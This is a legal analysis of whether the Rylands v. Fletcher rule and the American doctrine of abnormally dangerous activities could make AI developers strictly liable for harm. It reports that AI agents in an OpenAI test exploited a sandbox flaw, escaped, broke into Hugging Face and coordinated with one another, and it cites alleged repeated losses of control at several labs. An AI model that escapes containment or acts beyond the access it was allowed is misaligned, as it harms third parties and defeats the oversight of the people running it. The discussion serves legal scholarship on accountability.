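# Limits of the Rylands v. Fletcher Analogy for Liability for AI Harms

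## The rule in Rylands v. Fletcher and its proposed use for AI

The rule in Rylands v. Fletcher is part of English tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for harm outside any contract. Under the rule, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they took all reasonable care. English judges established the rule in the 1860s in a dispute over a leaking mill reservoir. American courts later built on it a wider doctrine for what they call abnormally dangerous activities. Some lawyers now propose either the English rule or the American doctrine as a model for making AI developers pay for the harm their systems do. A striking example for the proposal came in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another company. How well the analogy holds depends on which element of the rule and which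 kind of AI harm is being considered.

### The flooded mine

John Rylands owned a cotton mill in Lancashire and hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir to supply it. He took no part in the work. The site lay above abandoned coal workings, with five vertical shafts full of soil and rubbish. The contractors found the shafts while digging but, as Chan-Wei recounts in *A Thing Less Likely to Do Mischief*, did not tell Rylands. In December 1860, soon after the reservoir first filled, the water broke through under its own weight and ran down the shafts and along the old passages into a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Fletcher closed the mine after a second flood in 1861.

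Fletcher's difficulty was that Rylands had not been careless. The contractors had, but an employer is not ordinarily liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. Fletcher sued in negligence and lost in the first court by a majority. On appeal in 1866, the Court of Exchequer Chamber unanimously found in his favour, in a judgment given by Mr Justice Blackburn. Blackburn held that anyone who for his own purposes collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there "at his peril" and must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it gets out. He allowed a defence if the claimant was at fault and, perhaps, if the escape was due to an act of God, meaning a natural event that nobody could have guarded against.

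The judges in Rylands v. Fletcher had worse floods in mind than the one in Fletcher's mine. In 1864, the Dale Dyke dam had burst and killed 238 people. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) compares the mood in court to the mood after a major industrial explosion.

The House of Lords upheld the decision in July 1868, in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Lord Cranworth said the keeper of the thing is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but spoke of a "non-natural use" of the land. He probably meant only that people, not rain or gravity, had put the water there. Later judges read much more into the phrase, as the Privy Council's *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* (2026) explains in a judgment on a leaking petrol station. They required the use to be out of the ordinary and carry special danger, which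 narrowed the rule considerably.

### What a claimant must show today

Lord Bingham restated the rule for modern conditions in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). With some later refinement by the Privy Council, the elements in English law are these:

1. The defendant brought a thing onto land and kept it there, acting on its own account. It need not own the land.
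2. The thing was dangerous: the defendant recognised, or ought to have recognised, an exceptionally high risk of harm if it got out, however unlikely that seemed.
3. The defendant was making a non-natural use of the land, in the later sense of that phrase.
4. The thing escaped, which means that it passed from land the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside it.
5. The escape caused damage of a foreseeable kind, one that the defendant could reasonably have expected. The claimant does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen how the escape came about. Damage to property counts; whether injury to people counts is unsettled.
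6. No defence applies. *The Demise of the Rule in Rylands v Fletcher?* (1995) lists act of God, the unforeseeable act of a stranger, the claimant's own fault, the claimant's consent, benefit common to both sides, and authority under a statute.

Liability of this sort is strict, meaning that the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Negligence, the ordinary basis of tort claims, makes people pay only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a quarry firm hires good people, follows every standard and clears the area before blasting rock, but a stone still goes through the roof of a nearby house. The householder would lose in negligence because the firm took reasonable care, but would win under strict liability by proving that the blast threw the stone.

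Strict liability does not treat the blasting as wrongful or stop the firm from continuing it. The legal scholar Roderick Bagshaw, whom the Privy Council quotes with approval, calls Rylands "a rule about who pays when things go wrong". This matters to people who want AI development to continue without strangers bearing its costs.

Several American judges disliked the rule in Rylands at first, and the chief justice of New Hampshire thought it would obstruct useful work. American law nevertheless generalised it into strict liability for physical harm from abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. Liability attaches to the activity, so the claimant does not have to show that something crossed from one piece of land to another.

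Australia abandoned the rule in Rylands in 1994, in Burnie Port Authority v General Jones. A contractor's careless welding on the authority's premises had started a fire that did A$2.5 million of damage to another firm's property. The High Court held the authority liable in negligence and, by five judges to two, declared that negligence had absorbed the rule. The majority found the rule hard to interpret and weakened by decades of exceptions. They also believed that most claimants who could win under it would win in negligence.

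England, Canada and New Zealand still apply the rule, and the House of Lords declined to follow Australia in 2003. But Lord Bingham observed in that case that few if any English claimants in the previous sixty years had won on Rylands alone. Anyone who proposes the rule as a model for a new industry has to address that record.

### Why the analogy attracts people

Part of the appeal is fairness. Rylands gathered the water to run his mill, and Fletcher had no share in the mill and no control over the reservoir. An AI company likewise builds its models for its own profit, and some of the risk falls on people who never bought or used them. On the Privy Council's account of the rule, someone who creates an exceptional risk for others should bear the loss if the harm occurs. Liability depends on who created the risk and does not strictly require profit, so a public body acting for the public good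 can be liable too.

A negligence rule also leaves the victim to bear whatever harm remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. For most activities, that remaining harm is tolerable. It could be large for AI if nobody yet knows how to make a capable system dependable, and a developer liable only for negligence has no financial reason to consider it when deciding what to build or test.

Negligence is also hard to prove from outside the firm. A claim usually requires expert evidence on what a competent firm in the industry would have done, and the defendant holds most of the information. The Privy Council cited the case before it as an example. Lillian Russell, who said that petrol from a filling station had contaminated her land, had failed to prove the oil company negligent. A person harmed by an AI system would face at least as much difficulty, because the developer holds the training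 records and test logs, and even the developer only partly understands how the model works.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but must still prove that the defendant's system caused the damage, which can itself be difficult with AI.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, gives a short version of the whole case. He starts from AI companies' own reports that their models are quickly getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the guardrails on them are imperfect. He argues that advanced AI therefore creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. American law already has a category for such activities, which includes blasting and handling nuclear waste. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the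 person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could recover the full sum from either. Courts would then not have to work out from current research what reasonable care in AI development looks like, and the prospect of large damages would push companies towards better safeguards.

American courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of physical harm to people or property, whereas a hacked server mostly results in lost money or stolen data. Porcaro acknowledges this problem, the main legal weakness in his argument, but thinks the doctrine could be extended, especially to cyberattacks with physical effects. He adds that state legislatures could make the change themselves.

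Porcaro's main example is the OpenAI breakout in July, which he describes as a test of an advanced model with few safeguards, by a company that, according to Reuters, took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the breach. Those facts seem to support an ordinary negligence claim, but they are weak evidence about the risk that remains when a developer takes proper care, which is the risk that strict liability exists to cover. His argument depends on that remaining risk being high, and the incident cannot establish whether it is.

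### English law on AI harm in 2026

The fullest account of the English position is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is a group of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge who holds the office of Master of the Rolls. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's job as clarifying how English law applies to new technology. Its statements carry weight but do not bind any court. This one is 130 pages long and covers unintended harm.

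Overall, the taskforce concludes that existing law can cope. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its view that there is generally no liability without fault for these harms, except product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which typically applies only where the AI forms part of a tangible product. The Act would probably cover a robot lawnmower with a faulty model inside, but it would not cover a chatbot on a website. SCL lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation as the doctrines available for AI disputes, and does not include Rylands.

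Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided any opinion on what the law should be, so the document is not a verdict against strict liability for AI. Lavy also acknowledged the gap that interests supporters of Rylands, where someone deploys an AI system reasonably and it still does harm.

A few weeks later, the UK Human Rights Blog, which is written by barristers, applied Rylands directly to AI. It argues that an AI agent that can get out and conspire with other agents is certainly a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes. It sees a case for a new form of strict liability but thinks the courts are unlikely to create one, because most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence. A developer that had no reason to suspect a flaw, much as Rylands had no idea of the shafts, might escape liability the first time. After that,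 the developer knows more about what its agents can do, and a repeat is much easier to call careless. This reasoning resembles that of the Australian majority in Burnie and is open to the same reply, that a person with a claim in negligence may still be unable to prove it.

Legislators may change the law before judges do. The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act. The European Union's revised product liability directive does cover software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, it protects consumers and not businesses, and a claimant must still prove that the product was defective. A separate European proposal on liability for AI harm in general was withdrawn in 2025.

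Courts have had little precedent on AI harms to draw on. At the end of July 2026, Porcaro wrote that someone would sooner or later argue in court that AI is ultrahazardous, implying that no one had yet done so. In England, even negligence, the ordinary route to liability, appears not to have been applied to AI failures so far, according to the Legal Statement as quoted in the Law Gazette. For now, arguments for and against the analogy rest on old decisions about water, gas and explosives.

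### Four test cases

"AI harm" covers events that have little in common legally, so an element of Rylands may be present in one and absent from another. Four test cases show these differences.

The most ordinary case is harmful output from a released chatbot. For example, a user asks a company's public chatbot about a medicine, and the answer gives a dangerous dose. The company deliberately made the model available to the public, so nothing has escaped in the sense that Rylands requires.

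In the second, a user misuses a released model. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude in attempted break-ins. Here too the company had chosen to make the model available, but the hackers decided to use it for harm.

The third is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing to help with crime. A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers takes something the developer was trying to contain.

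The last is an agent breaking out of a developer's internal test, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running two models, one already released and one still in development, in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that linked the sandbox to the outside, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information about the test they were taking. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found about 1,200 agents in contact through a message board they had set up themselves. No human directed the attack, and it began inside an enclosure OpenAI had built to contain the models.

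## Escape, deliberate release and the acts of third parties

A claimant under Rylands must trace the harm to something that escaped the defendant's control. A claim over harm from AI may fail because the developer released the system deliberately, so that nothing escaped, or because a third party, such as a hacker, used it to cause harm. Both obstacles carry more weight in English law than in American law.

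### What counts as an escape

The House of Lords settled the meaning of escape in 1946. An inspector from the Ministry of Supply was working in J. Lyons & Co.'s munitions factory when a shell exploded, killing one man and injuring her and others. She did not allege negligence. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), she argued that makers of high-explosive shells were strictly liable to people on the premises as well as those outside. The Lords held in *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* that she could not win without an escape, and the explosion had happened inside the factory. A neighbour whose wall fell in the same blast would have had a much better claim. This seemingly arbitrary distinction follows from treating the rule as a relative of nuisance, the tort that protects interests in land.

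Sixty-six years later, the Court of Appeal made the requirement harder to meet in *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012). Mark Stannard kept about 3,000 tyres at his tyre-fitting business in Hereford. An electrical fault started a fire, the tyres fed it, and it destroyed Robert Gore's premises behind the business. The trial judge found that Stannard had not been negligent but held him liable under Rylands. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) explains that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the tyres had stayed where they were. Only the fire escaped, and Stannard had not brought it onto his land. Estates Gazette reports a further ground, that tyres are not exceptionally dangerous in themselves.

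### Weights, output and conduct

After Stannard, a claimant suing an AI developer would have to identify the dangerous thing and show that the same thing escaped. The weights are the most natural choice, because a developer accumulates them and stores them on particular machines. A thief who steals weights makes a copy and leaves the original in place, whereas the water in Rylands left the reservoir. This difference should not defeat a claim, because the danger is that an outsider can run the model, and a copy is enough for that.

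It is less certain that the rule covers model weights. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 8. The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher*, confines the rule to accumulations of physical objects, but weights cross a network as a signal. An old case gives some support for a wider view. In 1902 the Privy Council was willing to apply the rule to stray electric current from a Cape Town tramway that had disturbed a telegraph cable, although the telegraph company lost because its equipment was unusually sensitive.

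Stannard makes it hard to apply Rylands to an agent that breaks out of a test, because a model can attack another company over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's machines. The weights are then like the tyres, which stayed on the defendant's premises, and the model's commands are like the fire, which spread. A claimant could answer with Blackburn's 1866 examples, which included straying cattle and the fumes from a neighbour's alkali works. The owner of the works does not collect the fumes, which are a by-product of what he keeps there, and the damage that cattle do depends on how they behave once they are out. On that view, the dangerous thing is the running agent, and it has escaped once it acts on computers outside the developer's control. No English court appears to have decided the point.

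A chatbot's answer is the weakest candidate. The company produces it on request and sends it to the person who asked.

The obvious substitute for land is the set of machines and accounts that the developer controls, and the English definition of escape already refers to control as well as occupation. Physical boundaries would give strange results, because developers often run models in data centres that belong to cloud companies. If an agent attacked another customer whose servers were in the same building, nothing would have left the premises, and the claim would fail under Read. Judges have considered loosening the land requirement before. In Crown River Cruises v Kimbolton Fireworks (1996), the High Court saw a case for extending the rule to dangerous things kept on a vessel on a river.

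### Releasing something on purpose

*Insurance between neighbours*, an article on the Stannard litigation, describes the keeper's duty under Rylands as a strict duty to keep dangerous things in. That duty fits a developer guarding its model weights, but it hardly fits a company that publishes its weights or opens a chatbot to the public.

Lawyers usually cite the English case *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985) on deliberate release. Police officers fired a gas canister into a gunsmith's shop to flush out a dangerous man, and the shop caught fire. The judge held the police liable in negligence because they had fired the canister with no firefighting equipment present. Lawyers generally read the case as putting deliberate releases outside *Rylands* and leaving them to trespass and negligence.

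In Crown River Cruises, debris from a firework display on the Thames set fire to a moored vessel. The judge thought the rule might apply to a deliberate release if the defendant had not aimed it at the claimant's property. That is compatible with Rigby, where the police did aim at the shop. But the judge in Crown River Cruises did not find anyone liable under Rylands, so his suggestion carries limited weight.

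Most AI releases are deliberate and aimed at nobody, so this suggestion is the best argument in English law for someone harmed by a public chatbot or by published weights. It would do little for a user who asks about a medicine and is told a dangerous dose, because the user asked for the answer and the vessel's owners had not asked for the debris. A stranger harmed by someone else's use of published weights is closer to the position of the vessel's owners, but would still have to address the other person's act.

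American law avoids much of this difficulty because its doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities requires no escape. Blasting firms are strictly liable even though they set off their explosives on purpose. Likewise, a developer's deliberate release of a model would not by itself be a defense.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real event to an escape in the Rylands sense, because the agents left OpenAI's enclosure and caused the harm on another company's computers.

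The August 2026 post on the UK Human Rights Blog analyses the incident as if both companies were English. It argues for strict liability largely because negligence is hard to prove when a system's inner workings are obscure. But it describes modern Rylands as a minor branch of private nuisance for isolated escapes from land.

The post predicts that judges will hesitate to create a new strict liability, partly because another tort might fill the gap. Trespass to goods covers direct interference with someone's property, and in 2026 the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable under this tort for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But the post identifies no decision on an unintended intrusion into a victim's database, and OpenAI did not mean to enter Hugging Face's systems. If claims in trespass and negligence both failed, Hugging Face might have no remedy, and people want a rule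 like Rylands for such cases.

California relied on different law when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public bodies to act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an order stopping the unlawful practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,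 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

Although nuisance and Rylands are closely related, Bonta's case rests largely on fault. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, left off safeguards it uses on its public models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he proves all this, the court will not need to decide whether a careful developer would also have been liable.

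OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This could help the company in a negligence case, because it suggests that other competent firms had not solved the problem either. Under strict liability, it would count against the company as evidence that the danger remains even when developers take care.

Florida pleaded strict liability, negligence and public nuisance when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns a released chatbot, where the comparison with an escape is weakest. The strict liability claim is probably for product liability rather than for an abnormally dangerous activity. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the trial court in the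 first major chatbot suit has held that chatbots are products.

Hugging Face's losses are a further obstacle because they were mainly data and money, whereas Rylands developed through cases about floods, fires and fumes. *Tortious liability under Rylands v Fletcher*, a guide for law students, cites Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1966) for the rule that a claimant cannot recover purely economic loss. The facts of Weller are close to those of an AI escape. Auctioneers who had lost business when the cattle markets closed sued a research institute, alleging that a virus had escaped from it and infected cattle nearby. They recovered nothing because they owned nothing that the virus could damage. Hugging Face is better placed, since the agents interfered with its own systems, but a court would still have to accept copied or altered data as damage to property. Businesses that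 only relied on Hugging Face's service would be in the auctioneers' position.

Read could also limit claims after a breakout. Bonta alleges that experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure as well. An outsider harmed only by that intrusion would have no claim under the English rule, because the agents did the damage inside OpenAI's systems.

### When a stranger causes the escape

English law allows a defence if a stranger caused the escape, meaning someone the defendant had no control over. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor of an Australian building and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's stock below. The Privy Council held that an owner who keeps a reasonable water system and takes reasonable care is not responsible for an escape that a third person maliciously causes.

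The Court of Appeal applied the act of a stranger defence in 1956, in Perry v Kendricks Transport, after children put a lighted match to the petrol tank of a disused coach and another boy was burnt. It also held that the keeper remains liable if the claimant shows that the stranger's act was of a kind the keeper should have anticipated and guarded against.

A claim over stolen weights would depend on that limit. Developers know that criminals and hostile states want their models, and Ramakrishnan treats poor protection of weights as one way developers create a risk of misuse. A claimant could therefore easily show that someone might try to steal the weights. But a court that then asks what the developer should have done to prevent the theft is asking about reasonable care, so the claim becomes one in negligence and Rylands adds very little.

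A developer whose agent escapes on its own cannot rely on the defence that a third party caused the escape, because software is not a person in law and its behaviour therefore cannot be the act of a third party.

### Keepers and sellers in American law

American law gives a third party's act less weight. Under section 522 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity stays strictly liable even if the harm results from another person's innocent, negligent or reckless act that nobody could have expected. The section does not mention deliberate wrongdoing, which includes theft and hacking.

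In Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund Insurance (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the keepers of explosives strictly liable for a blast that thieves set off. The thieves broke into the explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and the blast damaged buildings over a wide area. The court reasoned that the thieves' crime did not excuse the keepers, because an explosion at the store was the very danger that made storing explosives hazardous.

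In Burkett v Freedom Arms (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon refused to hold a gun maker strictly liable for a shooting. Ramakrishnan cites the decision for the principle that the danger must be "inherent in the activity itself" and not arise from improper use. He finds that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on those who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. A developer that releases a model is in much the same position as the gun maker, and the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 are in the position of the shooter.

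Stolen model weights resemble the explosives in the Alaska case Yukon Equipment because both are dangerous things that the owner was trying to keep locked up. But the thieves in that case set off the explosives where they were stored, whereas weights do no harm on the developer's server and become dangerous when the thief runs them somewhere else. In that respect they are more like a stolen gun, and North Carolina's highest court held in 2013 that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone takes it and commits a crime with it. To rely on Yukon Equipment, a claimant would have to show that theft is the main danger of keeping powerful weights, just as an explosion is the main danger of keeping dynamite.

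### Misuse and careless modification

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability, uses two examples to argue that strict liability for misuse would go too far. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and steals from it. In the other, a developer supplies a model's weights to a university, which carelessly trains the model further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, which Ramakrishnan doubts any court would accept. The developer of a general-purpose model can neither foresee nor easily insure against everything that other people might do with it.

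His deeper objection is that a developer cannot charge for all the benefits it creates. A good programming tutor helps many people who never pay the company that built it. If the company must pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it will hold back features that are worth having. His example is a chatbot asked about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would make the chatbot refuse far too often. Some defenders of strict liability, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, would have governments subsidise beneficial AI development to correct for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the incentive, because the company would still save money by blocking any particular answer that might lead to a claim.

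He would give much less protection to a chatbot that gives plainly false information. He suggests that courts should let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, so the injured person would not have to show what the developer did wrong. If courts accept this, the user who received a dangerous dose could win without relying on Rylands.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that misuse is one of the risks that make releasing some models dangerous. The Oregon court could separate the sale of a gun from its improper use, but AI developers do not separate release from misuse when they assess their own models. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House they would test models for misuse, including whether a model makes weapons easier to develop. If a company judges a release partly by what hostile users could do with the model, a court can reasonably do the same.

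A narrower version of the proposal, which Ramakrishnan associates with Weil and with Renee Henson, would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help, and not to harm from capabilities such as sending e-mail efficiently. Under that version, the developer would probably not be strictly liable in either the tutoring or the university example.

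Ramakrishnan objects that capabilities differ by degree. A model might conduct a long cyberattack by itself, find flaws in sophisticated code, or find flaws only in simple code. Deciding which of these is abnormally dangerous means weighing the expected harm, and he thinks courts do that more openly under negligence. This objection is not decisive, because any category of dangerous activities has an uncertain edge, and once a court had classified a capability, it would not have to examine each developer's precautions. His argument that strict liability ignores benefits is harder to answer, because a model that finds security flaws also helps the people who repair them.

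That argument is weaker against strict liability for breakouts. The public gains nothing when an agent gets out of a test, and making the developer pay for the damage would not cause any chatbot to refuse a legitimate question. But strict liability might discourage testing. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability already gives developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do.

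### Proving that the model caused the harm

Causation is easiest to prove where the developer keeps records. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model privately, and the victim of a cyberattack may never discover which model was involved. As Ramakrishnan points out, this difficulty of proof rewards a developer for choosing the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, the developer must also consider that a court may find the riskier choice careless, a deterrent that strict liability removes. Stolen weights cause the same problem of proof, because a thief has no reason to keep records that a victim could use.

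Strict liability does remove one part of the causal question, because the claimant need not show that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its model, caused the harm. In negligence, if a developer skipped a safety test and the model later gave harmful advice, the claimant would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and changed what the developer did. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models can make this difficult to prove, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable.

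Ramakrishnan answers that American courts often relax the proof of causation once a claimant has strong evidence of carelessness. In Gardner v National Bulk Carriers, a sailor fell from a ship and was found to be missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness would formally be irrelevant, and judges might demand stronger proof of causation, a step Ramakrishnan calls speculative. If he is right, a claimant with good evidence that a developer was careless could find causation harder to prove under strict liability than in negligence.

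## Non-natural use, abnormal danger and foreseeable damage

A claimant who can prove that a model caused the damage must still show that the developer's activity was dangerous enough to carry strict liability. English law is probably more favourable to claimants on this point than American law, because a developer in England cannot defend itself by showing that its activity is common or useful. The claimant must also show that damage of that kind was foreseeable, which is difficult with a technology that people fear partly because nobody can predict what it will do.

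### Exceptional danger in English law

In Transco, water leaked from a council's three-inch pipe serving a block of flats, and the embankment supporting a gas main collapsed. The House of Lords held in 2003 that the council was not liable, because an ordinary water pipe creates no exceptional danger. Lord Bingham also required the use to be "extraordinary and unusual" for its time and place. Three of the other judges thought that exceptional risk itself made a use of land special. The claim failed on either view, so the Lords did not have to choose between them.

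The choice matters for AI because a data centre is not unusual on an estate full of them. On Lord Bingham's view, a developer might therefore avoid liability for a very dangerous model because its neighbours also ran data centres.

In Rubis v Russell, decided by the Privy Council on 13 March 2026, about 24,000 gallons of petrol had leaked from a pipe at a filling station in Nassau. Rubis accepted that petrol is exceptionally dangerous if it escapes, but argued that filling stations are an ordinary sight in the Bahamas. Lord Leggatt, giving the judgment, rejected this argument. The Rylands rule applies if the activity is specialised, meaning that a large proportion of people do not carry it on, and exceptionally dangerous if it leads to an escape. It is fair to expect people to tolerate risks that they all impose on one another, such as leaks from household plumbing, but most people do not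 store petrol in bulk.

Rubis nevertheless won its appeal because no court had properly decided whether petrol from this leak had reached Lillian Russell's land. The Privy Council sent that question back to the Bahamian court. It would have had no reason to send the question back if the rule could not apply, so the ruling on non-natural use was a necessary part of the decision.

In his remarks on personal injury, Lord Leggatt pointed to the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a heap of colliery waste slid onto a Welsh school and nearby houses and killed 144 people. If the rule protected only interests in land, the owner of the heap would be strictly liable for damage to the school building but not for the deaths of the children. He plainly found that result unattractive but left the question open. To rely on the rule, an English claimant with a physical injury, such as a patient harmed by a wrong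 dose, would need the courts to adopt the view he favoured, that it covers personal injury.

The UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce and another* (2016) governs how much weight Rubis carries in England. English courts normally follow the Privy Council but are not bound to, and they should not normally follow it over a decision that does bind them. The Privy Council can override such a decision by expressly directing English courts to treat its ruling as English law, but it gave no such direction in Rubis. That leaves a possible conflict with Stannard, where two judges also relied on the stock of tyres being normal for a tyre business. A High Court judge could avoid the conflict by treating Stannard as a case about things that were not dangerous enough. Richard Buckley, an emeritus professor of law, thinks Rubis could revive strict liability where negligence is very hard to prove, according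 to the New Law Journal's *Has Rylands v Fletcher come back from the dead?* (2026).

If English courts follow Rubis, training the most advanced models will easily count as specialised. The developer could not argue that proper care makes the work safe. It also could not rely on the public benefits of AI, because Lord Leggatt left the balancing of benefits to planning and other authorities. The court would consider how likely and how severe the damage would be if the thing escaped. Weights that let a thief break into hospital networks could meet that test, but those of a modest translation model would not.

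This is open to the objection that the Australian High Court raised when it abandoned the rule. *Strict Liability Restricted* quotes the majority's worry that if water can be a dangerous substance, almost anything can be, in sufficient quantity. Justice Brennan answered that danger and non-natural use must be read together. We need the same answer for AI, because harmless and dangerous models consist of the same kind of numbers, just as a glass of water and a reservoir hold the same substance.

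In Rubis, Lord Leggatt described the harm covered by the rule as "physical damage caused by a tangible thing which escapes from land". This description helps developers, although he was distinguishing Rylands from private nuisance and had no reason to consider software.

### The American tests

Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

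1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or goods;
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to remove the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not in common usage;
5. the unsuitability of the activity to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

The court weighs these six factors together, and a claimant need not establish all of them. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, replaces them with two requirements, and a claim fails unless both are met. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

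"Everyone involved" includes users. A criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud is not taking reasonable care, so the danger of misuse does little to satisfy the first requirement. The relevant risk is that a model will cause harm even when its developer and users all take reasonable care.

Common usage is harder to apply to AI, because few companies build advanced models but many people use them. The official comment on section 20 addresses a similar situation, in which a single company supplies a town's electricity. It treats the activity as in common usage because the wires reach most buildings. Many American courts have reasoned in much the same way about underground petrol tanks, on the ground that most Americans buy their fuel at filling stations, but this argument failed in Rubis.

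### Training, testing, release and use

The outcome in an American court therefore depends heavily on how the claimant describes the activity. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter is plainly in common usage. Porcaro proposes strict liability for both testing and using advanced models, and his proposal for use would immediately face the objection that such use is common.

Offering a general-purpose chatbot to the public is much like supplying electricity, but releasing a model with restricted access is less so. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave one powerful model only to selected parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A court could hardly call that restricted release common, although choosing the recipients carefully would also reduce the risk.

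Training an advanced model is uncommon, but the training is a calculation in a data centre and usually hurts nobody. The claimant would have to argue that the danger lies in creating and keeping something that could be stolen or could act on its own. That argument fits the English rule, which concerns dangerous things that someone keeps, better than it fits an American test based on the danger of an activity.

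Internal testing is the best candidate for a non-natural and abnormally dangerous use. Few organisations run autonomous agents with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, the public does not take part, and the danger arises during the test. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents by late August 2026. Failures at four organisations, including a government body set up to study AI risks, are better evidence than a single breakout that the risk remains even with reasonable care, though all four may have been careless. The claimant would also need to show physical harm, which the attack on Hugging Face did not obviously cause.

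### Does frontier development qualify?

Gabriel Weil believes that developing frontier models, the most capable models of their time, belongs in the same category as blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares it with activities that are uncommon and very risky even when done carefully, and he defended the classification again in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* in July 2026. He accepts that applying the doctrine to software development would extend it significantly, but argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous if they are persuaded that it carries a significant risk of human extinction. Renee Henson also defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI in a 2024 Temple Law Review article.

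The weakness in Weil's argument is that it asks a judge to accept a risk of extinction based on a forecast that experts dispute. In a blasting case, the judge can look at a long record of accidents. A claimant would do better to rely on the risk of cyberattacks, because the judge would not then need to take a view about extinction.

Ramakrishnan doubts that the classification would last. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, was not special. He said Chinese models with public weights would match it within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that as such capabilities spread, it becomes harder to call their development abnormal.

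This objection is only partly convincing. Many companies blast rock, and blasting is still abnormally dangerous, so a rise from five developers to fifty would not by itself amount to common usage. The objection becomes strong once ordinary businesses run such models themselves, for example to look for flaws in their own software. Strict liability would then cover a new capability but lapse as its use spread. Defenders of strict liability could accept that result, since the developer that introduces a dangerous capability adds more risk than the fiftieth developer to copy it.

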